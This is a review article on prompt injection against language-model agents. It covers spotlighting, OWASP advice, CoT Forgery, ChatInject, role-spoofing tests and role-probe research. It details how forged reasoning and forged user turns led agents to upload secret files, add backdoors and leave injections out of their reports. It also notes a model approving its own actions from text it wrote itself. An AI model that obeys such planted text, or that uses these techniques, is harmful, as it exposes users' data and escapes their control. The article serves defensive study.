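| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.6% | 32.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 configurations | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

Grok 4.20 gained the most, which suggests that it could often recognise a planted instruction but did not ignore it unless told to. Qwen 3 235B gained nothing. The injections were again fixed and not adapted to the models.

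A warning can also fail because the model doesn't recognise the attack. Ye and colleagues tested a warning against CoT Forgery, an attack in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. Their system prompt told models to look out for manipulative messages, especially forged reasoning. The attack success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b and fell only from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still treated the forged text as genuine. These are older and smaller models, and the figures come from a web forum reply that gives little detail about the method.

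### Marking the untrusted text

Besides warning the model, a developer can make the untrusted text look different. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to do this, which they call spotlighting. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

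- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the text. It is the simplest method, but an attacker who learns the symbol can type it and appear to end the untrusted passage early.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a symbol, so that a line from the venue's website might read "deposits^are^not^refundable". The model then has a reminder at every word that the text came from outside.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which represents data using a limited set of characters. The model has to decode the text to use it.

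Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these on 1,000 documents containing a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack worked more than half the time, and a warning alone made almost no difference. Adding delimiters roughly halved the success rate. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents and 8% when it answered questions about them, without harming its performance on standard language tests. Encoding cut these rates to 0% and 1.8%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often made mistakes with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

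These results looked very good, but the attack was simple and nobody adapted it to the defence. There is also some doubt about why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. In the team's experiments, this worked mainly by changing how the attacker's words were split into tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. If so, the marking may help more by garbling the phrases that usually trigger an injection than by showing the model where the text came from. An attacker might then find phrases that still work when garbled.

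Published figures for spotlighting on the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The newer results for warnings suggest that the value of spotlighting would vary widely between models, and that it would do little for a model that already resists simple injections.

### What to put in a system prompt

Security advice on this has been consistent for some time. After OpenAI announced GPT-4o mini with instruction-hierarchy training in 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested it. His post *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, on his blog Embrace The Red, showed that one user message could change the assistant's identity and extract a secret code. He advised developers not to rely on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. He also noted that wrapping untrusted text in delimiters, as OpenAI's guidance suggested, did not stop injection.

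OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, goes further. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, it advises developers not to treat a system prompt as secret or rely on it for security. Its recommendations match the three jobs fairly closely. OWASP recommends keeping passwords and keys in systems that the model can't read directly, enforcing strict limits on behaviour with checks outside the model, and using ordinary code to decide who is authorised to do what, in a way that people can audit. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends splitting them among several agents, each with only the permissions it needs.

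OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who reads the prompt learns the limit, but relying on the chatbot to enforce it would be a more serious mistake. A leak of the prompt matters much less if the bank's own software rejects transactions over the limit. Hiding the prompt wouldn't keep the limit secret for long, since people can work out many of a chatbot's rules by trying different requests and reading the replies.

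A system prompt is still the usual place to describe the model's task, tone, language and subject, and it works well when nobody is trying to defeat it. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models passed 96.6% of the cases in which the user's request was compatible with the system prompt. Safety policies and warnings are also worth including, since they are easy to add and can make failures rarer. In the office system, the mail agent's prompt could include instructions for writing a summary and a warning to be suspicious of odd requests. The password should stay in the harness, which can log in to the mail server without showing it to the model. The harness should also enforce any limit on who can receive the user's files.

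## Can an attacker imitate the model's own reasoning, or the user?

In role spoofing, an attacker makes untrusted text look as though it came from a source the model trusts, so that the model's rules seem to require obeying it. The two most useful sources to imitate are the model's own chain of thought and the user. In the office example, the venue's web page could include a passage that reads like the agent's private notes and concludes that the user has already approved sending the files. It could also include what looks like a new message from the user asking for them.

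### Why models trust their own reasoning

Ye and colleagues point out that reasoning is only useful if the model accepts its own conclusions instead of deriving them again before acting. They therefore consider reasoning more privileged in practice than the user's messages, even though it has no formal authority.

Safety training has made reasoning a more attractive target. OpenAI trained o4-mini and the gpt-oss models to reason about its safety policies in their chain of thought before responding, a method called deliberative alignment. Whether they refuse depends on this reasoning, so an attacker who can supply its conclusion may be able to avoid a refusal.

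Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, exploited this when the leading chat products displayed their models' reasoning to users. They distinguished between a justification phase, in which a model checks a request against its policies, and an execution phase, in which it works out the answer. Their attack altered reasoning that a model had displayed and put it back into the request. On 50 dangerous requests presented as teaching material, OpenAI's o1 refused about 98% without the attack and, in some cases, fewer than 2% with it. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from about 20% to 4%.

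Kuo and colleagues asked developers to consider whether showing safety reasoning is worth the risk. Hiding it makes an attacker's work harder, but Ye and colleagues later imitated the reasoning of models that hide it. They got the models to reveal some of it in their visible answers. They also found that several model families reason in a similar style, so samples from one could help an attacker imitate another.

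### CoT Forgery

Ye and colleagues developed CoT Forgery in late 2025 for an OpenAI contest to find model weaknesses, and they won. The attacker uses a second language model to write a short passage in the target model's reasoning style, concluding that a forbidden request is allowed, and then sends the request and the passage in a single message. The attack needs no access to the target model's weights, and in the tests the attacker tried each request only once.

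Ye and colleagues first tested forged reasoning in chat on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of the requests when given the bare request or a standard jailbreak. With forged reasoning added, the attack success rate rose above 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini. It reached 17–52% on the three GPT-5 models, which had additional safeguards, including checks on the model's reasoning. The average across the six models was 60%.

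The standard jailbreak figures came from OpenAI's published results, so that comparison is less exact than the one with the bare requests. A language model judged whether each reply supplied the requested information, so the results are a better measure of compliance than of the quality of the answers.

The second test involved agents, where the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the user. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent could run commands on a computer, and its workspace contained a file of secrets. They hid two versions of an injection in 100 Wikipedia pages. The standard version was an order to upload the file, written as if by the user. The other added a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified the upload.

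The standard injection worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26%. With the forged paragraph, success rose to 56–70% on every model. These figures count attempts to upload the file, whether or not it reached the attacker. In one published run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that uploading secrets was forbidden. It then accepted the forged reasoning and uploaded the file.

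### Persuasion or mistaken identity?

Forged reasoning might work because it gives the model a good argument, or because the model mistakes it for a conclusion it has already reached. Ye and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which.

In the first, they replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because of what the user was wearing. The attacks succeeded almost as often with absurd reasons (60%) as with plausible ones (63%), so the models apparently did not evaluate the reasons.

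In the second experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite each forged passage in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They then tested gpt-oss-20b, changing one feature at a time.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Different pronouns | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 42% |
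| Five characteristic phrases replaced | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences turned into normal prose | 26% |
| All of the style removed | 10% |

The first figure is lower than this model's rate of over 80% in the main test, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute levels. Sentence structure mattered most, but replacing a single phrase also made about a third of the successful attacks fail. The role tag was the same throughout, so none of these changes would have affected a model that identified its reasoning by the tag.

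Together, the two experiments make persuasion an unlikely explanation, but they don't fully establish that the model mistakes the source of the text. Rewriting a passage may change more than its style, since an invented policy could sound less official in ordinary prose. Compliance might also be a more natural continuation of text that reads like reasoning, whatever source the model attributes it to. Ye and colleagues' role probes provide more direct evidence that the model mistakes the source. The probes use a model's internal activations to estimate which role it assigns to a passage.

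### Forged reasoning on other and newer models

CoT Forgery also worked without modification on three Chinese models, succeeding 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on Minimax-M2. Ye and colleagues give no baselines for these models, so some of the success may be because they refuse less in general. Still, the results suggest the weakness did not come only from OpenAI's training.

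All of these models date from 2025. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist the attack. That fits OpenAI's finding that such attacks succeeded much less often against GPT-5.6 than against GPT-5.1.

Some newer open-weight models remain vulnerable. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, as agents that had to summarise a business document. A hidden injection in the document was meant to make the agent either connect to the attacker's machine and expose secret files, or add a backdoor to a software project and upload the altered code.

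The researchers compared plain instructions, presented as a security exercise, with passages written in each model's reasoning style. They tested each version with and without typed tags like those that mark a model's reasoning. They ran each combination 50 times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the whole goal.

| Injection | MiniMax-M2.5: connection | MiniMax-M2.5: backdoor | GLM-5.2: connection | GLM-5.2: backdoor |
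|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-style reasoning, typed tags | 42% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniMax-style reasoning, no tags | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-style reasoning, typed tags | 20% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM-style reasoning, no tags | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Plain instructions, with or without tags | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The plain instructions failed in all 400 runs, so an agent that passes a test of ordinary injections may still be vulnerable to forged reasoning. The agent was also less likely to tell the user about forged reasoning. Its final reply almost always mentioned the plain instructions, but when MiniMax-M2.5 read tagged reasoning in its own style, its reply left out the injection about 70% of the time.

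Illendula and colleagues note that forged passages in a model's own style may have worked better partly because they also contained a plan that suited that model. They made the passages from reasoning that each model had produced while doing the malicious task.

Typed tags can also affect whether an attack succeeds, which complicates Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models identify reasoning by style. On MiniMax-M2.5, adding the tags to text in the model's own reasoning style made the attack succeed about five times as often. In a separate chat test, Illendula and colleagues used short passages, many of which claimed that the model had already approved a request for protected customer records. Typed tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Removing such tags from untrusted text would help on some models, but some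 attacks would still work.

Part of the effect may come from the harness. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compares forged markers that become real special tokens with identical-looking markers that the harness splits into ordinary tokens. Under the default settings in its tests, the forged markers became real special tokens. Tests on open-weight models can therefore combine two weaknesses: a harness that lets attackers insert genuine markers, which a developer can fix with ordinary code, and a model that treats imitation markers as genuine.

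An attacker can also plant forged reasoning in an agent's memory, if the agent stores notes about earlier work and reads them later. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested this attack. An existing defence blocked the original forgeries but gave almost no protection against reworded ones, which succeeded 98–100% of the time on the stronger GPT models tested and 44% on the small Llama 3.1 8B. The paper concludes that the threat grows as models improve. Three models are weak evidence for that trend, and the improvement between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 is evidence against it. The defence's failure against reworded text is more informative, because it shows that a defence can block known forgeries without being able to detect new ones.

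### Does resistance make reasoning less useful?

Ye and colleagues think the newer closed models resist CoT Forgery in the wrong way. These models seem to have learned to distrust their own reasoning. They flag a passage because it doesn't sound like their thinking, when they should use its tag to identify it as user or tool text.

The argument is that a model able to identify where text came from could reject forged reasoning and still rely on its own. A model that uses style instead can't do this, because a good forgery has the same style as genuine reasoning. The model therefore has to treat both as suspect. Attackers can keep adjusting their text until it no longer looks suspicious, while the model has to use some of its capacity to check whether its real reasoning is legitimate.

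The model may also stop acting on conclusions it has reached. Its chain of thought would then be a less reliable explanation of its behaviour for the people and monitoring programs that read it. Ye and colleagues see the same problem with other roles. For example, a model that learns to distrust all requests to upload files will also distrust the user's legitimate ones, and the model, rather than the user, will decide what to upload.

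One premise of this argument is that models can't easily tell their own reasoning from imitations. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested something close to this on four open models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B). They gave each model chains of thought for science, maths and general-knowledge questions and asked whether anyone had changed the text. They had altered half of the chains, some drastically, for example by deleting the second half or substituting another model's reasoning.

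The models were no better than chance at noticing changes to their reasoning without a warning that changes were possible, and mostly only slightly better than chance with one. They were about as good at noticing changes to another model's reasoning, which suggests that they notice odd text in general rather than recognize what they wrote. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they could often find it, with success rates from 42.5% to 89.5% on one set of questions. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step.

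These results support Ye and colleagues' premise, since a model this poor at recognising its own reasoning would have trouble distrusting only forgeries. But the results come from open models, and the claim about distrust concerns closed ones. Napa and colleagues could not test closed models because the developers don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Their task was also harder in one respect than detecting CoT Forgery. They put the altered text where genuine reasoning belongs, whereas CoT Forgery puts forged reasoning in a user message or a tool result, where the tags give an extra clue to a model that pays even a little attention to them.

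There are other reasons to doubt that the downside is large. A model's explanation of why a passage is suspicious is weak evidence of how it detected the passage. It might notice the wrong tag but say that it refused because of the style. A model also wouldn't have to distrust all its reasoning equally. Genuine reasoning rarely concludes that a clearly forbidden request is fine, so the model could double-check conclusions of that kind and act normally on the rest. That check might be worth having anyway, because a model's real reasoning can be mistaken too.

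Training can also penalise indiscriminate suspicion. OpenAI's GPT-Red training did this by rewarding defending models for finishing their tasks as well as for resisting attacks. No loss of capability has been reported in GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that such training does little harm, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning still explains its actions as well as before. Testing that would require measuring how closely a model's actions follow its genuine reasoning before and after such training, which Ye and colleagues do not do.

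Their claim that this kind of defence is brittle has better support, because reworded forgeries worked well in agents' memories. The loss of useful information from the chain of thought is plausible but unproven.

### Imitating the user with a forged conversation

An attacker can also imitate the user, whose instructions an agent is supposed to follow. The standard injection in Ye and colleagues' agent test was a crude imitation, an order worded the way a user might word it. A more thorough imitation copies the format in which user messages reach the model.

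Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much more often an attack succeeds when it copies the model's chat template. They planted text in tool results so that part of each result looked like separate system and user messages. Across six open-weight models, the average attack success rate rose from 5% with plain text to 32% with the forged format on AgentDojo, and from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, both public benchmarks for agents. The gains varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51%, while the rate for Grok-2, whose template marks roles less clearly, rose from 6% to 19%.

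ChatInject also combined the two kinds of imitation. On the three models whose templates have markers for reasoning, Chang and colleagues added a brief sign of agreement formatted as the model's own thought. This raised the attack's success rate in five of six comparisons, with the largest increase on GLM-4.5, from 57% to 69% on InjecAgent. In another version, a forged conversation in which the assistant gradually agreed to the attacker's request raised the average success rate on InjecAgent to 52%. An attacker who can plant only one piece of text can therefore simulate the step-by-step persuasion that normally requires a real exchange.

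The averages cover only open-weight models, so some forged markers may have become real special tokens. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) describes a defence that prevents typed text from producing these reserved tokens. On some models, an instruction to treat the user's message as data stopped plain injections but not forged turns, and removing the reserved tokens stopped the forged turns. However, Chang and colleagues found that their attack also worked on closed models whose templates they did not know.

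### How well current defences distinguish the user from an impostor

Edelman and colleagues tested this kind of imitation on more recent models in October 2026. Their harness split every typed marker into ordinary tokens, so the attacker could not insert a real one. The injected text imitated both the format of a conversation and the way a user writes, making it look as though the agent had already replied and the user had then made a new request.

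Edelman and colleagues first used AgentDojo's simulated office, which includes tasks such as forwarding a security code from the user's email to a stranger. Models often refuse such requests even from a real user, so a model that refuses an injected request may have recognised the impostor or may object to the request itself. To separate these two explanations, the researchers also had the real user make the attacker's request, and divided the attack success rate by the rate at which the model complied with the user.

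| Model | Complied with the real user | Complied with the impostor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

A ratio of 100% means that the impostor succeeded as often as the real user. Claude Opus 5 complied with fewer than a third of the injected requests, but it complied with the real user no more often (the difference between 103.6% and 100% is within the margin of error). Its caution depended on what was requested, not on who made the request. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished the two to some extent, since the impostor succeeded only about two-thirds as often as the user.

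The ratio measures impersonation well, but not the risk to a particular system. An agent that refuses a dangerous request from everyone is safe from that request, however high its ratio. The ratio matters most when the attacker wants something a real user might reasonably ask for. A real user might ask the mail agent in the office example to email files, so that agent could not rely on its general caution.

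In their second test, Edelman and colleagues removed most of that caution by drawing the user's and the attacker's requests from the same pool of 24 tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tasks, which involved bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and a thermostat. In each run, the agent had to fetch some information for the user, and the result contained a forged request for a different task from the pool. Without an attack, every model made the correct tool call more than 95% of the time.

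The attacks succeeded in 100% of runs on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% on Claude Sonnet 5 and 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more resistant, with a 72.5% attack success rate, but on AgentDojo the impostor did almost as well as the real user. Claude Opus 4.8 showed some resistance on AgentDojo but none here. A model's score on one impersonation test is thus a poor predictor of its score on another.

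In these tests, Edelman and colleagues assumed that the injected text reached the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, an advantage that many real systems would not give. Real tools often escape text first, replacing characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes so that a program can tell where the text begins and ends. Escaping can make a forged conversation look less like a real one. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results by converting them to YAML, a common data format, so the figures from these tests are not directly comparable with other AgentDojo results.

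Edelman and colleagues therefore repeated the AgentDojo test on two models with escaping. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack did not succeed on Claude Opus 5. When they switched to JSON and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Escaping reduced the attack's success, but its effect on Claude Opus 5 depended heavily on the format. A developer who tested only the YAML version might have concluded that Claude Opus 5 was safe.

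Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on examples of this attack may eventually stop it, as seems to have happened with CoT Forgery on closed models. But they expect such a fix to be brittle, because a model could learn to reject the examples without learning to rely on genuine special tokens.

A model can also mistake its own text for the user's without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and, in later turns, treats it as a real instruction. Because permission for consequential steps comes from the user, an agent that does this could approve its own actions. Filtering web pages and email would not prevent this, because the model itself writes the misleading text.

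## Why do genuine role tags fail to settle who is speaking?

In the impersonation tests, the harness correctly tagged every injected passage as tool output, yet most models often acted on the passages as though the user had written them. To find out why, some researchers read models' internal activations, and others change one cue at a time to see which one the model follows.

### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

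In the office example, the web-reading agent might ignore the hidden request for either of two reasons. It might recognise the request as tool output, which has no authority however it is worded. Ye and colleagues call this role perception. Or it might have been trained on many attacks that ask for files and now reject anything similar, which they call attack memorisation.

Role perception and memorisation of known attacks are hard to tell apart when an attack resembles those used in training. They are easier to distinguish when the attack is new, because role perception would still work and memorisation might not. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on memorisation, since models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against people who keep rewording their attacks.

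When an attack succeeds, the model may have mistakenly attributed the request to the user, or it may have recognized the true source and obeyed anyway. The model's replies can't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish the two.

### How a role probe works

Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, that reflects the token's meaning in context. A probe is a simple classifier, trained separately from the model, that estimates one property of the token from those numbers.

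The obvious way to build a role probe would be to train it on real conversations. But real user messages both carry a user tag and sound like a user, so the probe could learn either feature. Ye and colleagues avoided this as follows:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary text, mostly from the web, with no conversations among them.
2. They put each passage inside the model's real tags for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave 1,250 sequences.
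3. They ran the model on every sequence and recorded the activations of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tags.
4. They trained a classifier to predict from one token's activation which tag surrounded it.

For an activation *h*, the probe gives each role *r* this probability:

P(r|h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probe is linear, so it only measures how far the activation extends in certain directions.

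All five copies have the same wording, so the probe can learn only how the tags change the activations. If it later gives a high reasoning score to text outside reasoning tags, something else about that text must be changing the activations in the same way. Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it worked on new passages and on correctly tagged conversations, which it was never trained on.

### Text keeps the role it sounds like

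Ye and colleagues first tried this on a short conversation in which gpt-oss-20b answered a beginner's questions about growing tomatoes. They scored the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside user tags. The table shows each kind of text's average score for its original role.

| Kind of text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
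| Model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. If the tags determined the role, the reasoning and the answers should have scored close to zero in the last column. With the correct tags, the user's questions scored 3% as reasoning and the answers 5%, so the probe was not simply calling everything reasoning.

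One conversation is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put everything inside tool tags, as in an indirect injection.

| Model | User score of user's text, in user tags | User score, in tool tags | Tool score, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
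| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags lowered the user score by 3 to 12 percentage points, never close to enough to outweigh the style. They affected text in the assistant's style even less, and it still scored 85–98% as assistant text inside tool tags.

A cue can be as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts right after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token from a "The" later in a sentence. Only the version without the space strongly raises the reasoning score.

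### Does confusion predict whether an attack succeeds?

If role confusion causes these attacks to succeed, attacks whose text scores higher for the imitated role should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with 626 jailbreak attempts, half using forged reasoning and half using the same arguments in ordinary prose. The forged reasoning scored 79% as reasoning on average, higher than the model's real reasoning (68%), while the ordinary prose scored 29%. Across all the attempts, the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest-scoring group 90%.

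Users have no single writing style, so the researchers needed another way to vary the user score in attacks on agents. They placed one command, to upload a file of secrets, in 212 different frames. Some frames stated in plain words who had written the command, some copied message headers from other models' formats, and some gave no sign of a role. The researchers hid the framed commands in Wikipedia pages and ran 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Claiming to be the user therefore affected the activations in much the same way as a real user tag.

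Those frames might have been better attacks for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the claimed role. The user score still predicted success, with each 10-point rise multiplying the odds by about 1.8.

### The system role depends on position

The system role seems to depend more on where text appears than on its style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, with its correct tags, at the 100th token. The prompt scored about 5% as system text, while untagged text at the very start scored close to 100%. Even when the system prompt came first, the score fell quickly with each token.

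This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that models trained to separate roles gave special weight to the start of the input. It might also explain why long system prompts lose influence. On 160 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. The improvement is modest, and Ye and colleagues tested only one model. They note that training on system prompts differs a great deal between models.

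### A simple rule would work

Edelman and colleagues prove that the two-layer transformer mentioned earlier can identify the sender of every message, whatever the attacker writes, so the difficulty of the task does not explain these failures. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it, which flags any role name that follows a message-opening marker. In the second layer, the model finds the latest flagged role name, skipping its own.

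The construction has a setting, η, that controls how much an imitation marker counts. At η = 0, the model accepts only real special tokens and always identifies the speaker correctly. At η = 1, it also accepts imitations, so an attacker can fool it. But every value of η gives the same output in a conversation without imitation markers, so ordinary training doesn't push the model towards η = 0.

The same small transformer can also ignore markers and judge by content. It gives each word *x* the score log [P(x|user) / P(x|tool)], which is positive if the word is more common in user messages, and averages the scores over nearby words. Each rule fails against different attacks:

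| Rule for identifying the sender | Normal conversation | Imitated content | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Any marker, real or imitation | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real special tokens only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

(The results for content are only very likely, and depend on the messages being long and distinctive enough.)

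Edelman and colleagues therefore regard role confusion as a failure to generalise from normal conversations to attacks.

### Which cues do current models use?

Edelman and colleagues designed a test called "Who Said What". They give a model a conversation, pick a few words that appear in it only once, and ask the model whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". The test involves no tools or harmful requests, so the model's caution about dangerous actions can't affect the result.

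One version of the test uses misleading content without false markers. The researchers combine several real messages from different senders into one message, then ask about words from the middle. In the other version, every message is random web text, which gives no clue to the sender, and the researchers add imitation markers that suggest the wrong one. They use the most effective style of imitation for each model.

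Most models were often fooled by at least one version, but which one varied between models. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading content but failed when there were false markers. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than by markers. These differences would explain why the impersonation attacks in the previous section, which imitated both, were so effective. But the results changed with the exact wording of the question, so they are poor evidence for ranking models or for a general trade-off between the two weaknesses.

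### Training against one cue can shift reliance to the other

If models use several cues, training them to ignore one might just make them rely more on another. Edelman and colleagues studied this in a toy model, a two-layer transformer trained on artificial conversations. The "words" in user and tool messages came from different random distributions, and the model had to respond differently to each. Training had three stages:

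1. **Pretraining.** In 90% of the conversations nothing separated the messages. In the other 10%, ordinary tokens marked each message and its role.
2. **Instruction tuning.** Real special tokens marked every message, and the content always matched the role.
3. **Adversarial training.** In half of the conversations, some messages had content typical of the wrong role, and the model learned to respond according to the real role.

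After the second stage, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and resisted imitation markers, but imitated content still fooled it. After the third stage, it resisted imitated content but became vulnerable to imitation markers. An attack that combined both worked before and after the third stage, with only a small drop in its success rate.

Before adversarial training, the model attended mainly to the content of nearby messages. Afterwards, it attended mainly to role names that appeared to begin a message, but it did not distinguish real markers from imitations. It had not been trained to do so, because its training included no imitation markers alongside real ones.

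Edelman and colleagues checked this on a full-size model by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on "Who Said What" questions. They trained one copy against misleading content and the other against imitation markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had been trained on.

| Correct answers | Original model | Trained against content | Trained against markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
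| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked perfectly against new attacks of its own kind but hardly helped against the other. Because the original model already failed every attack, this experiment couldn't show the model shifting its reliance from one cue to the other, as the toy model did. The researchers also didn't train a copy against both kinds of attack. That copy might do well on all four rows, but an attacker could still look for a third cue, such as position.

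### Genuine tags still matter

Ye et al. and Edelman et al. agree that models infer roles from cues that an attacker can imitate, but disagree about how much the text's format matters. Ye et al. emphasise style, which overrides the real tags in their tests, although they also find effects from position and explicit claims. Edelman et al. find that models rely on a mixture of content and structure, which varies between models. In their view, a model could learn to ignore an attacker's style completely and still be vulnerable.

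*Same Bytes, Different Authority* provides good evidence that structure matters. When its tests changed forged markers from real special tokens to ordinary ones, keeping the text the same, the attack success rate fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. It fell by only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, because the model could still recognise the forged turn by reasoning about its text. With that model's reasoning suppressed, the rate fell by 50 points.

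A real special token carries authority, and an attacker who can insert one gains a lot. But models often still treat text that imitates a user as authoritative, even when it appears in a web page wrapped in a real tool tag. An ordinary token can also have the same effect as a special one. On Llama-3.1, replacing the special token's internal representation with that of the most similar ordinary token restored the attack.

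Two studies of conflicting instructions, neither mainly about attacks, also found that tags are one influence among several. *How Language Models Choose Sides* measures how much authority the system role adds. It takes the rate at which a model follows the system's instruction and subtracts the rate at which it follows the first instruction when both conflicting instructions are in the user's message. The difference was +45 points for Gemma-4-31B and +20 for gpt-oss-20b, but −29 for Llama-3.1-8B, which followed an instruction less often when it came from the system. It was +2 for Gemma-3-27B, whose template has no separate system role.

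In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated three things that normally change together: where an instruction appears, which role carries it, and what label introduces it in plain words. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models to instructions that conflicted over harmless matters, such as which file to write to or how to format a name.

Excluding replies that followed neither line, the first of two conflicting lines won 72–95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23–63% when they were in separate messages. An operator's policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines on every Qwen model. It won 63% of them on gpt-oss-20b and 76% on gpt-oss-120b, both of which OpenAI trained to rank roles.

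In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy was less effective in the system message than as labelled text in a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points across all 14 models. The system role may not be the cause, because these models' templates also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, and the gap disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no such tools. Laddha and colleagues used mostly one-line instructions, so the effect could also differ with a long, realistic system prompt.

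One of their results complicates the claim that position determines the system role. When a developer message came last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time, compared with 54–63% for the same labelled text in a user message. Ye and colleagues had found that gpt-oss-20b barely registers a late system prompt as system text. A tag may therefore affect behaviour in ways that the role probe doesn't detect, although the two studies used different roles, since OpenAI's format separates system from developer.

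### How much can the probes show?

Ye and colleagues ran their probes only on four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and tested attack success only on gpt-oss-20b. Larger models might represent roles more accurately, but outsiders can't check this on closed models because they can't access the activations. "Who Said What" needs only a model's answers, and its results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash suggest that the problem is not limited to small or open models.

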